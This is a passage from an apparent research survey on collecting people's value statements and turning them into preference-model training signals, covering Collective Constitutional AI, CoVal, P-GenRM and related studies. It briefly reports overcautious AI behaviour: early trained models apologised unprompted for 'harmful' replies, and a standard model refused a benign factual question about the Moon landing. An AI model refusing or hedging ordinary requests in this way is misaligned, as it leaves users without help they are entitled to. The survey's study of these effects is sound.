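Anthropic has run by far the largest interview studies of this kind. Anthropic (2025) had its Claude model interview 1,250 professionals about AI in their work, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Claude drafted a plan from the research goals, human researchers edited it, and Claude adapted its questions to each person's answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a second round, in which the company invited all users of Claude's website to an interview during one week in December 2025. The company collected 80,508 interviews in 70 languages.

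Every user answered the question "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Many first said they wanted to be more productive. When Claude asked what this would make possible, some described goals outside work, such as automating emails to have more time with family. The difference could matter to a preference model because someone who wants to leave work earlier may prefer a finished draft, while someone who wants to write better emails may prefer comments on a draft they wrote.

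The follow-up may also have created some of these answers. A person who hears "What would that enable for you?" can tell that "more productivity" isn't enough and may look for something more personal. Anthropic could estimate the effect by asking randomly chosen users a neutral question instead, such as whether they want to add anything.

Anthropic told these users that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. Its page about the tool also says the findings "help shape how we build Claude", which could mean anything from product decisions to training data. The interviews asked about hopes and fears rather than particular AI responses, so a developer would need ratings from the same people to find out whether their answers predict their preferences.

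### Whether the interviewer supplies the values

An interviewer model chooses the subject, suggests considerations and often writes the final text, so the statement may contain ideas from the model as well as the person. The clearest evidence comes from Blair and colleagues' study of respect, in which at least five of the 21 participants said the system's suggestions had led them to rethink or revise their definition.

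Participants labelled the test recordings after the dialogue, so the dialogue may have influenced the labels used to measure accuracy. Suppose the system suggested that picking up garbage was respectful, and the person then started to count it as respectful. A model given this exchange would predict their labels better than one given only their earlier explanations. The gain of nine percentage points may therefore come partly from capturing people's views better and partly from changing those views. Having another group label the same recordings without any dialogue would help to separate the two effects.

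Li and colleagues looked for such a change and found none. For each test question, about the same share of people said yes after GATE as after writing a paragraph. This is good evidence against a strong push in one direction, but the comparison would miss changes that cancelled out, with some people moving towards yes and others towards no. GATE also mostly asks questions, while the reflective dialogue proposes features that the person hasn't mentioned.

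Blair and colleagues regard some of this influence as useful. According to the psychological research they draw on, people facing an unfamiliar choice often construct a preference on the spot. Someone who has never thought about respectful behaviour among apple-picking agents may have no settled view to report, and a good suggestion can help them form one, but so can a bad suggestion. One way to tell good suggestions from bad ones would be to ask the person again a week later, without suggestions, and see whether the new view has lasted.

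Moral Graph Elicitation gives the model even more influence, because GPT-4 writes both the cards and the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway the votes. They could test this by showing some participants the reverse story, in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline. If most people judged that move wise too, the votes would depend more on GPT-4's storytelling than on the two values.

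The usual reply is that participants can ask for changes to a card until it satisfies them. This catches obvious mistakes, because people are well placed to notice them in a summary of their own views. But the one full interview that Klingefjord and colleagues print shows how this check can fail.

The participant had written that the girl should not have an abortion, because life is sacred to God. After several questions about her own life and faith, the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed, "As long as the person is a Christian." She explained that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would violate hers. The chatbot told her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although the researchers were collecting values for a graph meant to guide a shared model. She objected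 again. When the chatbot asked a third time, limiting the question to her own use of ChatGPT, she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview, and the transcript contains no revised card.

A developer might have good reasons not to build her condition into a public assistant. But leaving it out would be a decision about whose values to follow, and it should not happen unnoticed when a chatbot summarises what she said. A dataset that recorded only her final "yes" would show her endorsing a rule that she had explicitly rejected for most of the world's believers.

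Some participants endorsed a card that came from someone else's interview. Before showing a new card, the software searched for an earlier one that seemed to express the same value and, if it found one, showed that instead. When the researchers checked these matches, 95% of participants said the card represented them well. This suggests that the matching worked, but also that people will accept wording that did not come from their own answers.

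Endorsement shows that a person read the text and found it acceptable, but not that they would have raised the same points themselves, that nothing important is missing, or that the text distinguishes them from other people. Many PRISM-X participants endorsed their old statements but edited them anyway. People may also say yes out of politeness or because they want to finish, particularly after 15 minutes of questions.

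Asking users to choose between two replies tests a value statement more rigorously than asking them to approve it. Marek's system added a clause to his statement that he wants to know how sure experts are. He had never mentioned this, but he approved it. The system could show him several pairs of replies that differ only in whether they include this information. If he chooses the reply without it each time, the developer should remove the clause despite his approval.

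## Turning a statement into a training signal

Suppose a new writer tells an AI, "Be honest but kind", and then shows it their weak first short story. The AI could say bluntly that nothing is at stake in the plot, all the characters talk alike and nothing sets up the ending. Or it could be gentle, praising an image in the opening paragraph and suggesting that the writer give the main character something to want.

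Before training on the statement, a developer needs a way to turn it into scores or labels for pairs like this one. They can give the statement to the preference model as an extra input. They can instead have a language model decide which reply fits the statement better, then train on its decisions. Or they can merge many people's statements into one list of principles and have a language model apply the list.

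### Giving the statement to the preference model

A pooled model scores a response y to a request x. With conditioning, the preference model also reads the person's statement v, and the score becomes r(x, y, v). The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same apart from the extra input:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A, v) − r(x, B, v))))

To train this model, a developer needs data from people who have both written a statement and chosen between responses, as PRISM's participants did. Each training example contains a request, two responses, the person's statement and their choice. Given enough examples, the model can learn that people who write "don't flatter me" tend to choose blunt replies. It can then score responses for a new person who has written a statement but hasn't rated anything.

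The benefit is clearest when people want opposite things. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. A pooled model averages their choices and gives both replies about the same score, which satisfies neither user. A conditioned model can rank the replies differently for each user if their statements differ. But two beginners who both write "Be honest but kind" give the model the same v, so they get the same ranking even if one wants a blunt reply and the other a gentle one.

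A model may also learn to ignore v. If most statements ask for accurate and polite responses, the text rarely helps predict a choice, and training mostly teaches the model what everyone likes. When Chen and colleagues added a measure of similarity to each person's self-description, accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. A similarity measure is much cruder than a language model that reads the text, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from conditioning on v.

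Some developers skip the training and paste text about the user into the input of an existing preference model. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with up to ten of each user's past questions, and the models became less accurate than they were with no information about the user. They had been trained only on requests and responses, so they had not learned to use the extra text. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first turned the past questions into written criteria for the current question. A value statement is closer to a criterion than a list of past questions is, so pasting it in probably lowers accuracy less.

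The text can also influence the output when it shouldn't. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives an example in which a system has stored a note that the user enjoys a lively home full of visitors. When the user asks for help with a moody cat, the note shifts the reply towards gatherings and atmosphere. That study looked at an assistant's replies, but irrelevant text could distort a preference model's scores in the same way.

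Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, measured how often models make this mistake. Three people and five language models each judged whether a fact about a user should affect the reply to a request, for nearly 4,000 pairs of facts and requests. Each person marked about 20% of the pairs as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. One small model counted the fact that a user was creative as relevant to a simple factual question. When the researchers trained this model on the human judgements, the share of its "relevant" marks that matched the majority human view rose from 27% to 61%. Developers can therefore at least partly correct the tendency to overapply personal information, but they need human judgements to do it.

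### Having a language model choose

An AI labeller can use a person's statement to choose between two responses to a request, so the person doesn't have to compare any responses. The developer can use these pairwise comparisons to train a preference model, or to train the assistant directly with DPO. One sentence from one person can yield thousands of labels, but each label depends on the labeller's interpretation of that sentence, which may be wrong.

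There are at least two fair ways to apply "Be honest but kind" to the weak story. If kindness concerns tone, the reply still has to tell the beginner that the plot fails. The gentle reply never does, and the blunt reply contains no insults, so the blunt reply wins. If kindness limits how much criticism a beginner should face at once, and honesty only requires that everything in the reply be true, the gentle reply wins because it contains nothing false.

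Suppose the developer collects 100 labels for this pair, and 50 favour each reply. Let d be the score of the gentle reply minus the score of the blunt one, and let σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) be the predicted probability of choosing the gentle reply. The average loss is

L(d) = −½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − ½, which is zero only when d = 0. The best-fitting model therefore gives both replies the same score, so it learns neither a right nor a wrong preference between them from these labels. It predicts a 50% chance for each reply, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever one the person chooses.

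Now suppose the labeller picks the gentle reply all 100 times. The loss becomes −ln σ(d), which keeps falling as d grows, so training pushes the scores apart until the developer stops it. If training stops at d = 3, the model gives the gentle reply a 95% chance. The loss is then about 3.05 for a beginner who wanted the blunt reply. If beginners who write this sentence split evenly between the two replies, the average loss is about 1.55, more than twice that of the model that learned nothing.

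The 95% comes from the labeller's default, because the statement fits both replies. A developer could easily miss this, since 100 identical labels look like cleaner data than an even split.

An even split can also come from bias in the labeller rather than uncertainty. A labeller that always picks the first answer will produce one if the developer shuffles the order. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) tested an AI judge that chose between answers on behalf of described personas. The researchers varied which answer came first and which was labelled "A", giving four arrangements. The judge leaned towards the first answer, and it favoured the same answer in all four arrangements in only 54% to 55% of cases. Averaging across the arrangements removes a constant lean, but some of the disagreement was specific to each comparison and remained. A developer should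 therefore check that the labeller's pick stays the same when the answers are swapped before treating a split as evidence that a statement is ambiguous.

### How a labeller fills the gaps

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when written principles do not settle a choice. They used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, two public datasets in which people had chosen the safer or better of two responses. They had GPT-4o judge each pair against each of 21 principles separately, allowing it to express no preference.

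They call a pair of responses a consensus if at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other. If two principles favour different responses, the pair is a conflict. If no principle favours either, the pair is a case of indifference. The principles "be honest" and "be kind" would probably conflict over the story. Between 15% and 20% of the pairs were conflicts, which the labeller decided according to their own priorities.

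To find these priorities, the researchers ranked the principles by how often each was on the winning side of a conflict. They then compared each AI labeller's ranking with the human annotators' by calculating the percentage of pairs of principles that the two rankings put in opposite order. Identical rankings give 0%, fully reversed ones give 100%, and unrelated ones would average about 50%.

On HH-RLHF, the figure was 14% and 21% for two preference models that the researchers had trained on the annotators' choices. It was 35% for GPT-4o, 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53% for DeepSeek-V3. These general-purpose models mostly ranked support for democracy, human rights and non-Western views near the top, while the annotators prioritized rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. The gaps were smaller on PKU-SafeRLHF, where DeepSeek-V3 matched the annotators as well as the trained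 preference models did.

Newer models may rank the principles differently, but any labeller that has to pick a response will apply some ranking. The study suggests that choices teach a model people's priorities better than its general training does. However, it treated GPT-4o's judgements as the correct reading of each principle, which weakens all its figures. Human annotators went against the supposed consensus in 29% of such pairs on HH-RLHF, and some of those disagreements may be due to GPT-4o's errors.

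Asking people to write more may not solve the problem. Buyl and colleagues note that adding principles reduces indifference but probably creates more conflicts. More specific principles conflict less but leave more cases uncovered. If the beginner adds "and encourage me", the labeller has another reason to pick the gentle reply but still has no rule for how much criticism to leave out.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* adds that a label records only which response won, so nobody can later tell which principle the labeller set aside. A developer could keep the labeller's reasons and flag the conflicts for a person to check. The paper also points out that a fixed pair of responses leaves out other things an assistant might do. The best reply to the beginner may be to ask how much criticism they want, but training on only the blunt and gentle replies can't reward asking.

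### Combining statements with past choices

A person's past choices can show what they meant by a statement. If the beginner previously chose a frank critique of a poem over a flattering one, the blunt reply becomes the better guess. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference model from the Chinese company Alibaba that uses both statements and past choices.

P-GenRM takes as input the current request, the candidate responses, a sample of the user's past choices and any criteria the user has stated. It first writes a description of what the user probably wants in this situation, because the same user may want short answers while driving and more expressive ones at home. It then lists criteria, weights them and scores the responses against them.

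Its training had three stages. OpenAI's o3 model wrote example evaluations using both the past choices and the stated criteria, and P-GenRM learned to imitate a filtered set of them. In the second stage, P-GenRM received only a few past choices, had to infer the criteria itself and earned a reward:

R = 0.5 × coverage + 1.0 × outcome

Coverage is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation reflects the person's stated criteria or, in some cases, artificial criteria. Outcome is 1 if P-GenRM gave the higher score to the response the person chose, and 0 otherwise. An evaluation with a coverage of 0.6 and the right outcome receives a reward of 1.3, while one with full coverage and the wrong outcome receives 0.5. The last stage used harder pairs and dropped the coverage reward.

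The stated criteria thus help train the model, which can later work without them. They seem to have contributed less than the choices did. Without the last stage, accuracy on a version of PRISM was 63.8%. Removing the coverage reward as well lowered it to 62.7%, a drop that could be due to chance, and removing the outcome reward instead lowered it to 60.9%.

The complete system reached 65.3% on this version of PRISM, which earlier researchers had filtered to keep difficult pairs on which personal taste matters. A pooled model of the same size reached 63.3%. Three older personalised models did worse than the pooled model, scoring between 56.7% and 58.3%, so adding information about individuals does not guarantee better predictions. When P-GenRM wrote 16 evaluations for each pair, added evaluations based on eight similar users and averaged them all, it reached 68.1%. With only the evaluations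 based on similar users, it fell to 57.7%.

The two-point advantage over the pooled model doesn't measure the value of personal information on its own, because P-GenRM also reasons in writing and had different training. A smaller experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues comes closer. They gave o3 different information about PRISM participants, without training it, and asked it to predict their choices in a 15% sample of the data:

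| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| Self-description | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| Ratings of how much each quality mattered | 63.6% |
| Persona that o3 inferred from past conversations | 64.0% |
| Instruction to an AI | 64.2% |
| Persona, instruction and ratings together | 66.2% |

The instruction improved about two in every hundred predictions, while the self-description improved fewer than one. This fits the idea that a developer can apply an instruction more directly than a belief about life. The self-description helped no more than basic facts such as age and education. Combining several sources helped more than using any one alone, which suggests that the persona and the instruction contained partly different information.

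These differences are small, and the researchers give no margins of error. They averaged five runs, which reduces the randomness in o3's answers but not the chance variation in which pairs were sampled. The ratings may also have an unfair advantage, since participants gave them after making their choices.

A developer can also use a person's past choices to test a reading of their statement before training on it. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) have a language model describe a person's preferences from their past choices, then use the description to predict another choice. They discard descriptions that predict wrongly. Descriptions written without such checks tended to be generic or to focus on a single preference. For "Be honest but kind", a developer could write out both readings in full and keep the one that better predicts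 a few of the beginner's choices.

### Testing whether a model follows the individual

A model can predict a person's choices fairly well just by picking what most people like. To separate this from personalisation, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fits one scoring rule to a user's own choices and another to a random stranger's, then tests both on the user's held-out choices. The difference in accuracy is the gain from personalisation. The same test would work for a model conditioned on a statement. If the model predicts the beginner's choices as well from a stranger's statement as from the beginner's own, it isn't using anything specific to the beginner.

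The potential gain depends on how much people differ. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, a system from chess. Both methods used the same votes, so part of the apparent disagreement probably comes from ranking models from one person's limited number of comparisons.

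Ma and colleagues built pairs of responses that differ mainly in whether they suit one particular user. For each of 2,830 questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the user's own criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the personal criteria, the responses written to meet them averaged about 4.9 out of 5, and the others averaged about 1.5.

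With no information about the user, the best model still picked the right response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues think this is because personal criteria partly overlap with general quality. When given the user's actual criteria, models chose almost perfectly. Current models therefore seem to apply clear criteria easily, and the hard part is finding out what the criteria are. But Gemini wrote the responses to meet or avoid the criteria, so one response always fit them better. In many real pairs, as with the two replies about the story, the person's words support either choice.

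AI judges also overestimate how much people like personalised replies. In a study by Zhang, Liu and August, five language models each wrote a generic reply and one tailored to facts about the user that people had marked as relevant. Human annotators rated 54.6% of the tailored replies as no better than the generic ones. Every AI judge rated the tailored replies higher than the annotators did, and even the best judge's ratings correlated with theirs at only about 0.37. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33, and they were judging on behalf of strangers, who might have rated the replies differently.

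Several of the open models gave higher ratings to replies that explicitly mentioned something about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", whereas the annotators hardly cared. In the story example, a labeller with this bias might choose a reply that opens with "Since you want honesty and kindness", whatever comes next. Models that often wrote such phrases also tended to rate them highly as judges, so a developer who uses one model to both write and judge replies could reinforce the habit.

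*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) relies on a person's record instead of a general statement. Its AI judge receives one evaluator's past judgements, data on how they used the interface and the reasons they gave afterwards. It first predicts whether the evaluator has any preference between two responses, and then which one they prefer. A labeller that works from value statements could use a similar first step to flag pairs where the statement doesn't favour either response. The developer could then leave those pairs out or ask the person.

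### Merging many statements: Collective Constitutional AI

When a developer trains one assistant for everybody, people's statements have to influence the same model. The best-documented attempt to do this is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. It built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with AI-generated labels based on a written list of principles, or "constitution". Anthropic's staff had previously chosen these principles.

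Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot participants without that background had often submitted off-topic statements. On the voting website Polis, participants could agree with a statement, disagree or pass. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30.

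The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". They doubt that these examples affected the outcome, since only the earliest voters were likely to see many of them. But the examples could have influenced the statements those voters wrote, and through them, later participants.

Participants added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The researchers report 34 per person, which matches the number of votes per statement. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training could not fulfil, such as reporting crimes, which left 275.

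To choose among the statements, the researchers first used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions, and found two. They then gave each statement a "group-aware consensus" score by multiplying the estimated probability of agreement in one group by that in the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72. Multiplying prevents the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. In the unfiltered data, the groups had 708 and 386 members, so a statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 40% of the smaller one would have 79% support overall but score only 0.40.

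Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They matched the length because they knew training worked with a constitution of that size, but they had no independent reason to think 95 was the right number.

*Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's October 2023 account of its own work, describes how the company merged similar statements. Anthropic combined three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination into a single principle, which began "Choose the response that" and favoured the least racist, sexist or discriminatory response. Each idea then counted once, however many people had submitted it. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better, and is not sure it made the right decision.

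About half the ideas in the public list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid. Statements such as "AI should have emotion" had too little support to be included. The list also left out two statements the groups disagreed on, one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The selection therefore removed many of the statements that would have been most useful for distinguishing people's preferences.

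### Training on the public's list

The researchers trained two models, one on the public list and one on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. For each request in a database, a grader model decided which of two responses better matched a principle. The researchers used these labels, together with human choices about helpfulness, to train a preference model for the reinforcement learning stage.

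Anthropic explained, in an earlier description that Buyl and colleagues quote, that the grader applies one principle at a time and uses each one many times. When two principles conflict, the label depends on which one the grader applies. A principle about friendliness would favour the gentle reply to the beginner, while one about honesty might favour the blunt one. If the grader applied both equally often, the labels would split and the score difference would again be zero. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model and gave no principle extra weight, even though some probably matter more to people.

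The first versions of both models were annoying. One answered "hey" by apologising for its previous responses, which it called inappropriate and harmful. The training data contained so many examples about avoiding harm that the preference model rewarded caution far more than helpfulness, and the researchers had to reduce the weight of those examples. They also reused the same database of requests for both models. Anthropic calls this a likely mistake because the database may have had no requests relevant to some of the public's principles. A principle about disability, for example, can affect training only if the responses differ in how well they serve disabled people.

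The finished models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who compared their answers found them about equally helpful. In a separate comparison about harm, the standard model led by 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of the time. This difference was barely statistically significant. The score is labelled "harmlessness" in one place in the paper and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

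The clearest difference was in social bias. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine areas the researchers tested, with a particularly large improvement for disability. Some individual answers also changed in the expected direction. For example, when asked whether the Moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

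These results show that replacing the list changed the model, but the researchers had no direct test of whether the model followed the public's principles. They also did not ask the participants whether they preferred the new model's answers. A participant who wrote "be honest but kind" could see their idea reach the final list and still dislike how the model applied it.

### What has followed

In early 2025, *C3AI* noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a set of principles follows each one. It also described an experiment in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make an assistant relatively harmless, while specific principles did more to steer the details of its behaviour. This difference matters for value statements because they are usually general.

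Buyl and colleagues studied conflicts using the 21 starting statements from Collective Constitutional AI. The share of conflicts they found suggests how often a list like this leaves the decision to the labeller. The final public list had more principles, and different ones, so its rate could be higher or lower.

Other researchers have questioned who should write the rules. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) combines the public's wishes with the knowledge of experts, who may be better at turning a broad aim into a rule a model can apply. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers Collective Constitutional AI a promising step towards more democratic alignment, but describes it as a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly answers this criticism, since a statement needed support in both opinion groups. But the method protects only the groups it finds in the votes, so if 30 people in a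 group of 386 shared an unusual need, the other 356 could still outvote them.

Huang and colleagues suggested making general principles more specific by showing participants examples of a model's behaviour and asking them to judge particular cases. CoVal uses part of this idea by tying people's criteria to particular requests.

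## Scoring responses against criteria written by a crowd

A value statement such as "be balanced" allows many different answers when a user asks, "would universal basic income help the us economy?" The AI could list arguments on both sides, report what happened in trials or explain where the idea came from. In OpenAI's CoVal dataset, people said which of these they wanted for that question. One asked for a brief account of how the idea arose, and another for examples of places that had tried it. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected these criteria to find out why a crowd prefers one response to another. Each criterion applies to a single request, unlike PRISM's general instructions.

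### Ranking responses and rating criteria

CoVal grew out of a survey in which OpenAI compared people's views with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. All had to be able to read English, and more than a third lived in the United States.

OpenAI used synthetic requests built around parts of the Model Spec that people might reasonably judge differently, such as expressing uncertainty or being empathetic. For each request, a model came up with different views of the ideal answer and wrote responses to match them, and the researchers picked four at random. When the user asked whether people should stop eating beef, one response listed the considerations and left the decision to the user, one defended personal choice, one appealed to culinary heritage, and one told people to stop.

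Each participant saw up to 20 requests and ranked the four responses to each, first by their own preferences and then by what would be best for the world. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10. A positive rating meant that a response should meet the criterion, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and a rating further from zero meant that the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Other participants never saw these, so each was rated only by the person who wrote it.

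Participants first took a short quiz on how to write criteria. It taught them to prefer criteria a reader could check over matters of taste, and criteria specific to the request over general ones. This probably prevented many answers like "be nice". It may also have discouraged people from mentioning qualities that matter to them but are hard to check, such as warmth.

Each set of criteria took roughly six hours of participants' time in total, because about 17 people worked on each request and a typical participant spent about 22 minutes on it.

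### What the researchers removed

Language-model classifiers then removed criteria that did not follow the instructions (such as "+1" or "I like this"), were too subjective or self-contradictory, were unclear, or had little to do with the request. The researchers also dropped some requests, leaving 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria.

That is an average of 15.4 criteria per request. If everyone who worked on a request saw the same six ready-made criteria and all six were kept, participants wrote about nine of the 15, or roughly one usable criterion for every two people.

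One deleted criterion was "be neutral and take a position on one side". No response can do both at once, but the writer may have wanted a neutral account followed by a conclusion. Asking the writer could have settled this, but a classifier can only keep or delete the text.

Hitzig and colleagues released the result in two versions. CoVal-full keeps every usable criterion with its ratings, including spelling mistakes and conflicting criteria. CoVal-core has at most four criteria per request, and about 95% of requests have exactly four. To make the core version, the team used language models and human review to reword every criterion as something a response should do, merge overlapping ones, and pick the highest-rated ones that did not conflict.

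### How a response gets its score

In the full version, each criterion that a response meets adds or subtracts points. The number of points is the criterion's mean rating m multiplied by the fourth root of n, the number of people who rated it. The total is then divided by the highest achievable score:

score = (sum of m × n^(1/4) over the criteria met) / (highest achievable sum)

Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to their brother, and the list has three criteria. Sixteen people give criterion A, "give reasons for and against", a mean rating of +6. Multiplying 6 by the fourth root of 16, which is 2, makes A worth 12 points. Only its author rates criterion B, "suggest a written agreement", and the rating is +9, so B is worth 9. Sixteen people give criterion C, "tell the user what to do", a mean rating of −5, so C is worth −10. The best possible response meets A and B and avoids C, for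 21 points.

| Criteria met | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 21 | 1.00 |
| A only | 12 | 0.57 |
| A, B and C | 11 | 0.52 |
| B only | 9 | 0.43 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.10 |

The fourth root is a compromise between adding up the ratings and averaging them. A sum would give A 96 points, and B's 9 would hardly count. With the mean alone, B would outweigh A because of one person's rating. With the fourth root, a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with the same mean and a single rater.

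Averaging the ratings hides disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion +10 and eight rate it −10, its mean is 0 and it has no effect on the score, just like a criterion nobody cares about.

The core version scores responses more simply, by dividing the number of criteria met by the number on the list. With four criteria, a response can score only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Both rules depend on judging whether the response meets each criterion. A developer with thousands of responses would probably use a language model for this, which is more reliable for some criteria than for others. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of AI advice on privacy, safety and security, compared a model's scoring with that of human researchers. The correlation was 0.96 for factual criteria but 0.78 for more subjective ones about how the response delivered its advice. Many of CoVal's criteria are also about delivery,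 such as a request for a "culturally respectful tone".

### Testing the scores on new responses

Hitzig and colleagues already had people's rankings of the original responses, but the same people had written the criteria after reading those responses. For a fairer test, they ran a second study with 982 people and 140 of the requests. It included 685 earlier participants, who saw only requests they had already worked on, and 297 new participants from 31 countries.

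Each participant ranked three responses to each request. The first was the crowd's favourite from the first study. For the second, a language model rewrote that favourite up to three times, each time to meet another criterion from the full list. For the third, the model made the same number of rewrites but aimed only to improve general helpfulness and clarity.

Individuals preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, for both versions of CoVal and for both returning and new participants. The researchers also averaged people's rankings into one crowd order for each request. CoVal-full scores matched the crowd's order for 75% of the pairs of responses, and CoVal-core scores for 76%.

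The second figure is higher partly because averaging removes individual disagreement. If 62 of 100 people prefer the response that CoVal scores higher, CoVal matches the crowd's ranking of that pair but predicts only 62% of individual choices. The criteria, like a pooled model, therefore predict a crowd's ranking better than one person's choices.

The score also agreed with the crowd less often in the original study, on 61% of pairs for the full version and 58% for the core. This is surprising because people had written the criteria while looking at those responses. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the studies directly, since the original responses had a wider range of scores. But according to their results, a wider range should make the order easier to predict.

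A likelier explanation is how the team made the new responses. Rewriting a response to fit popular criteria will usually raise its score, and people may also prefer the rewrite because it is fuller or clearer. Comparing the two rewrites would be most informative, since both were revised the same number of times and only one used the criteria, but the published accuracy figures average over all three pairs. The original 58% to 61% may be the better guide for responses that nobody has edited to fit the criteria.

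### When two scores are close

Hitzig and colleagues also fitted a logistic curve to estimate how likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring of two responses, given the gap between their scores. People preferred the higher-scoring response much more reliably when the gap was large than when it was small, where the score predicted their choice only slightly better than chance. The researchers attribute this to noise in the criteria and to real ambiguity in what people want.

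This seriously limits the scores' usefulness for training a preference model, which often has to rank several decent, similar responses to the same request. Suppose people choose the higher-scoring response in 52% of close pairs and 70% of distant ones. If a developer labels the higher-scoring response as the winner in 1,000 pairs of each kind, about 480 of the close labels and 300 of the distant ones will contradict the person's choice.

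The developer could leave out the close pairs, or train on the probabilities instead of on winners. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52% chance of being preferred corresponds to a score difference of only 0.08, and a 70% chance to 0.85. Either method keeps the model from becoming overconfident, but neither shows which of two similar responses people would like better.

Ties are another problem, and the "little over 60%" excludes them because it covers only pairs with different scores. In one CoVal prompt, the user asks for help with forging documents and paying bribes to adopt a child from Guatemala. Two of the prompt's four core criteria are that the response should not give instructions for illegal acts or make bribery seem normal. A one-line refusal would meet both and score 0.5. GPT-5-Chat's actual reply also scored 0.5, although it warned that the plan was dangerous for the child and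 suggested several lawful alternatives. It received no credit for explaining the illegality, apparently because the criterion also required it to mention potential criminal penalties.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies the same weakness in sums of points generally. Responses that meet different criteria can get the same total, and a criterion's fixed points reflect its importance, not how well it separates the responses being compared. If every response cites evidence, a criterion about evidence cannot help to choose between them, however many points it carries.

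The paper's remedy is a method from educational testing that treats each criterion like an exam question and estimates a response's quality from the whole pattern of passes and failures. When used to train a small language model, it raised the average score on four sets of criteria by 1.7 points over a standard training method, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard criteria in medicine and science. But the method assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality. This is often untrue of CoVal-full, because its participants wanted different things.

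### Whether the supplied criteria shaped the answers

CoVal's participants rated six ready-made criteria before they wrote any of their own. Hitzig and colleagues say the ready-made criteria helped people with the task, but accept that these criteria may have anchored the answers or missed concerns specific to the request. Some people may also have decided that the list already covered what mattered to them.

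The scoring rule also favors the supplied criteria. About 17 people rated each one, so it carries roughly twice the weight of a participant-written criterion with the same mean rating. If many participants shared a wish that the researchers did not foresee, it would enter the list as several separate criteria with one rater each.

Asking people to write first would reduce the anchoring. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of judgements about how AI agents handle personal information, uses this order for a similar reason. Its annotators submit their labels, preferred response and an explanation before they see an AI's analysis, and can then revise their answers. CoVal's participants could write their own criteria, then rate the supplied ones and a few from other people. Rating other people's criteria would also give the written criteria more than one rating.

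The four responses may have narrowed people's ideas as well. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five computer science graduate students rank CoVal's responses to a request and describe how an AI should answer it. The students then spent about 35 minutes exploring a much larger tree of possible answers, organised by the decisions behind them, and all five revised their descriptions. In one request, a user asked why skin-whitening products are popular in parts of Asia. One student first wanted the AI to begin with the harm these products do, but after seeing more options preferred an answer that gave the historical and commercial background and asked what the user wanted to explore.

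The study had five participants and no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the extra options from the effect of another half hour of thought. Two of the five ended up less confident in their views, and one of them explained that "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident."

### What changed when language models merged criteria

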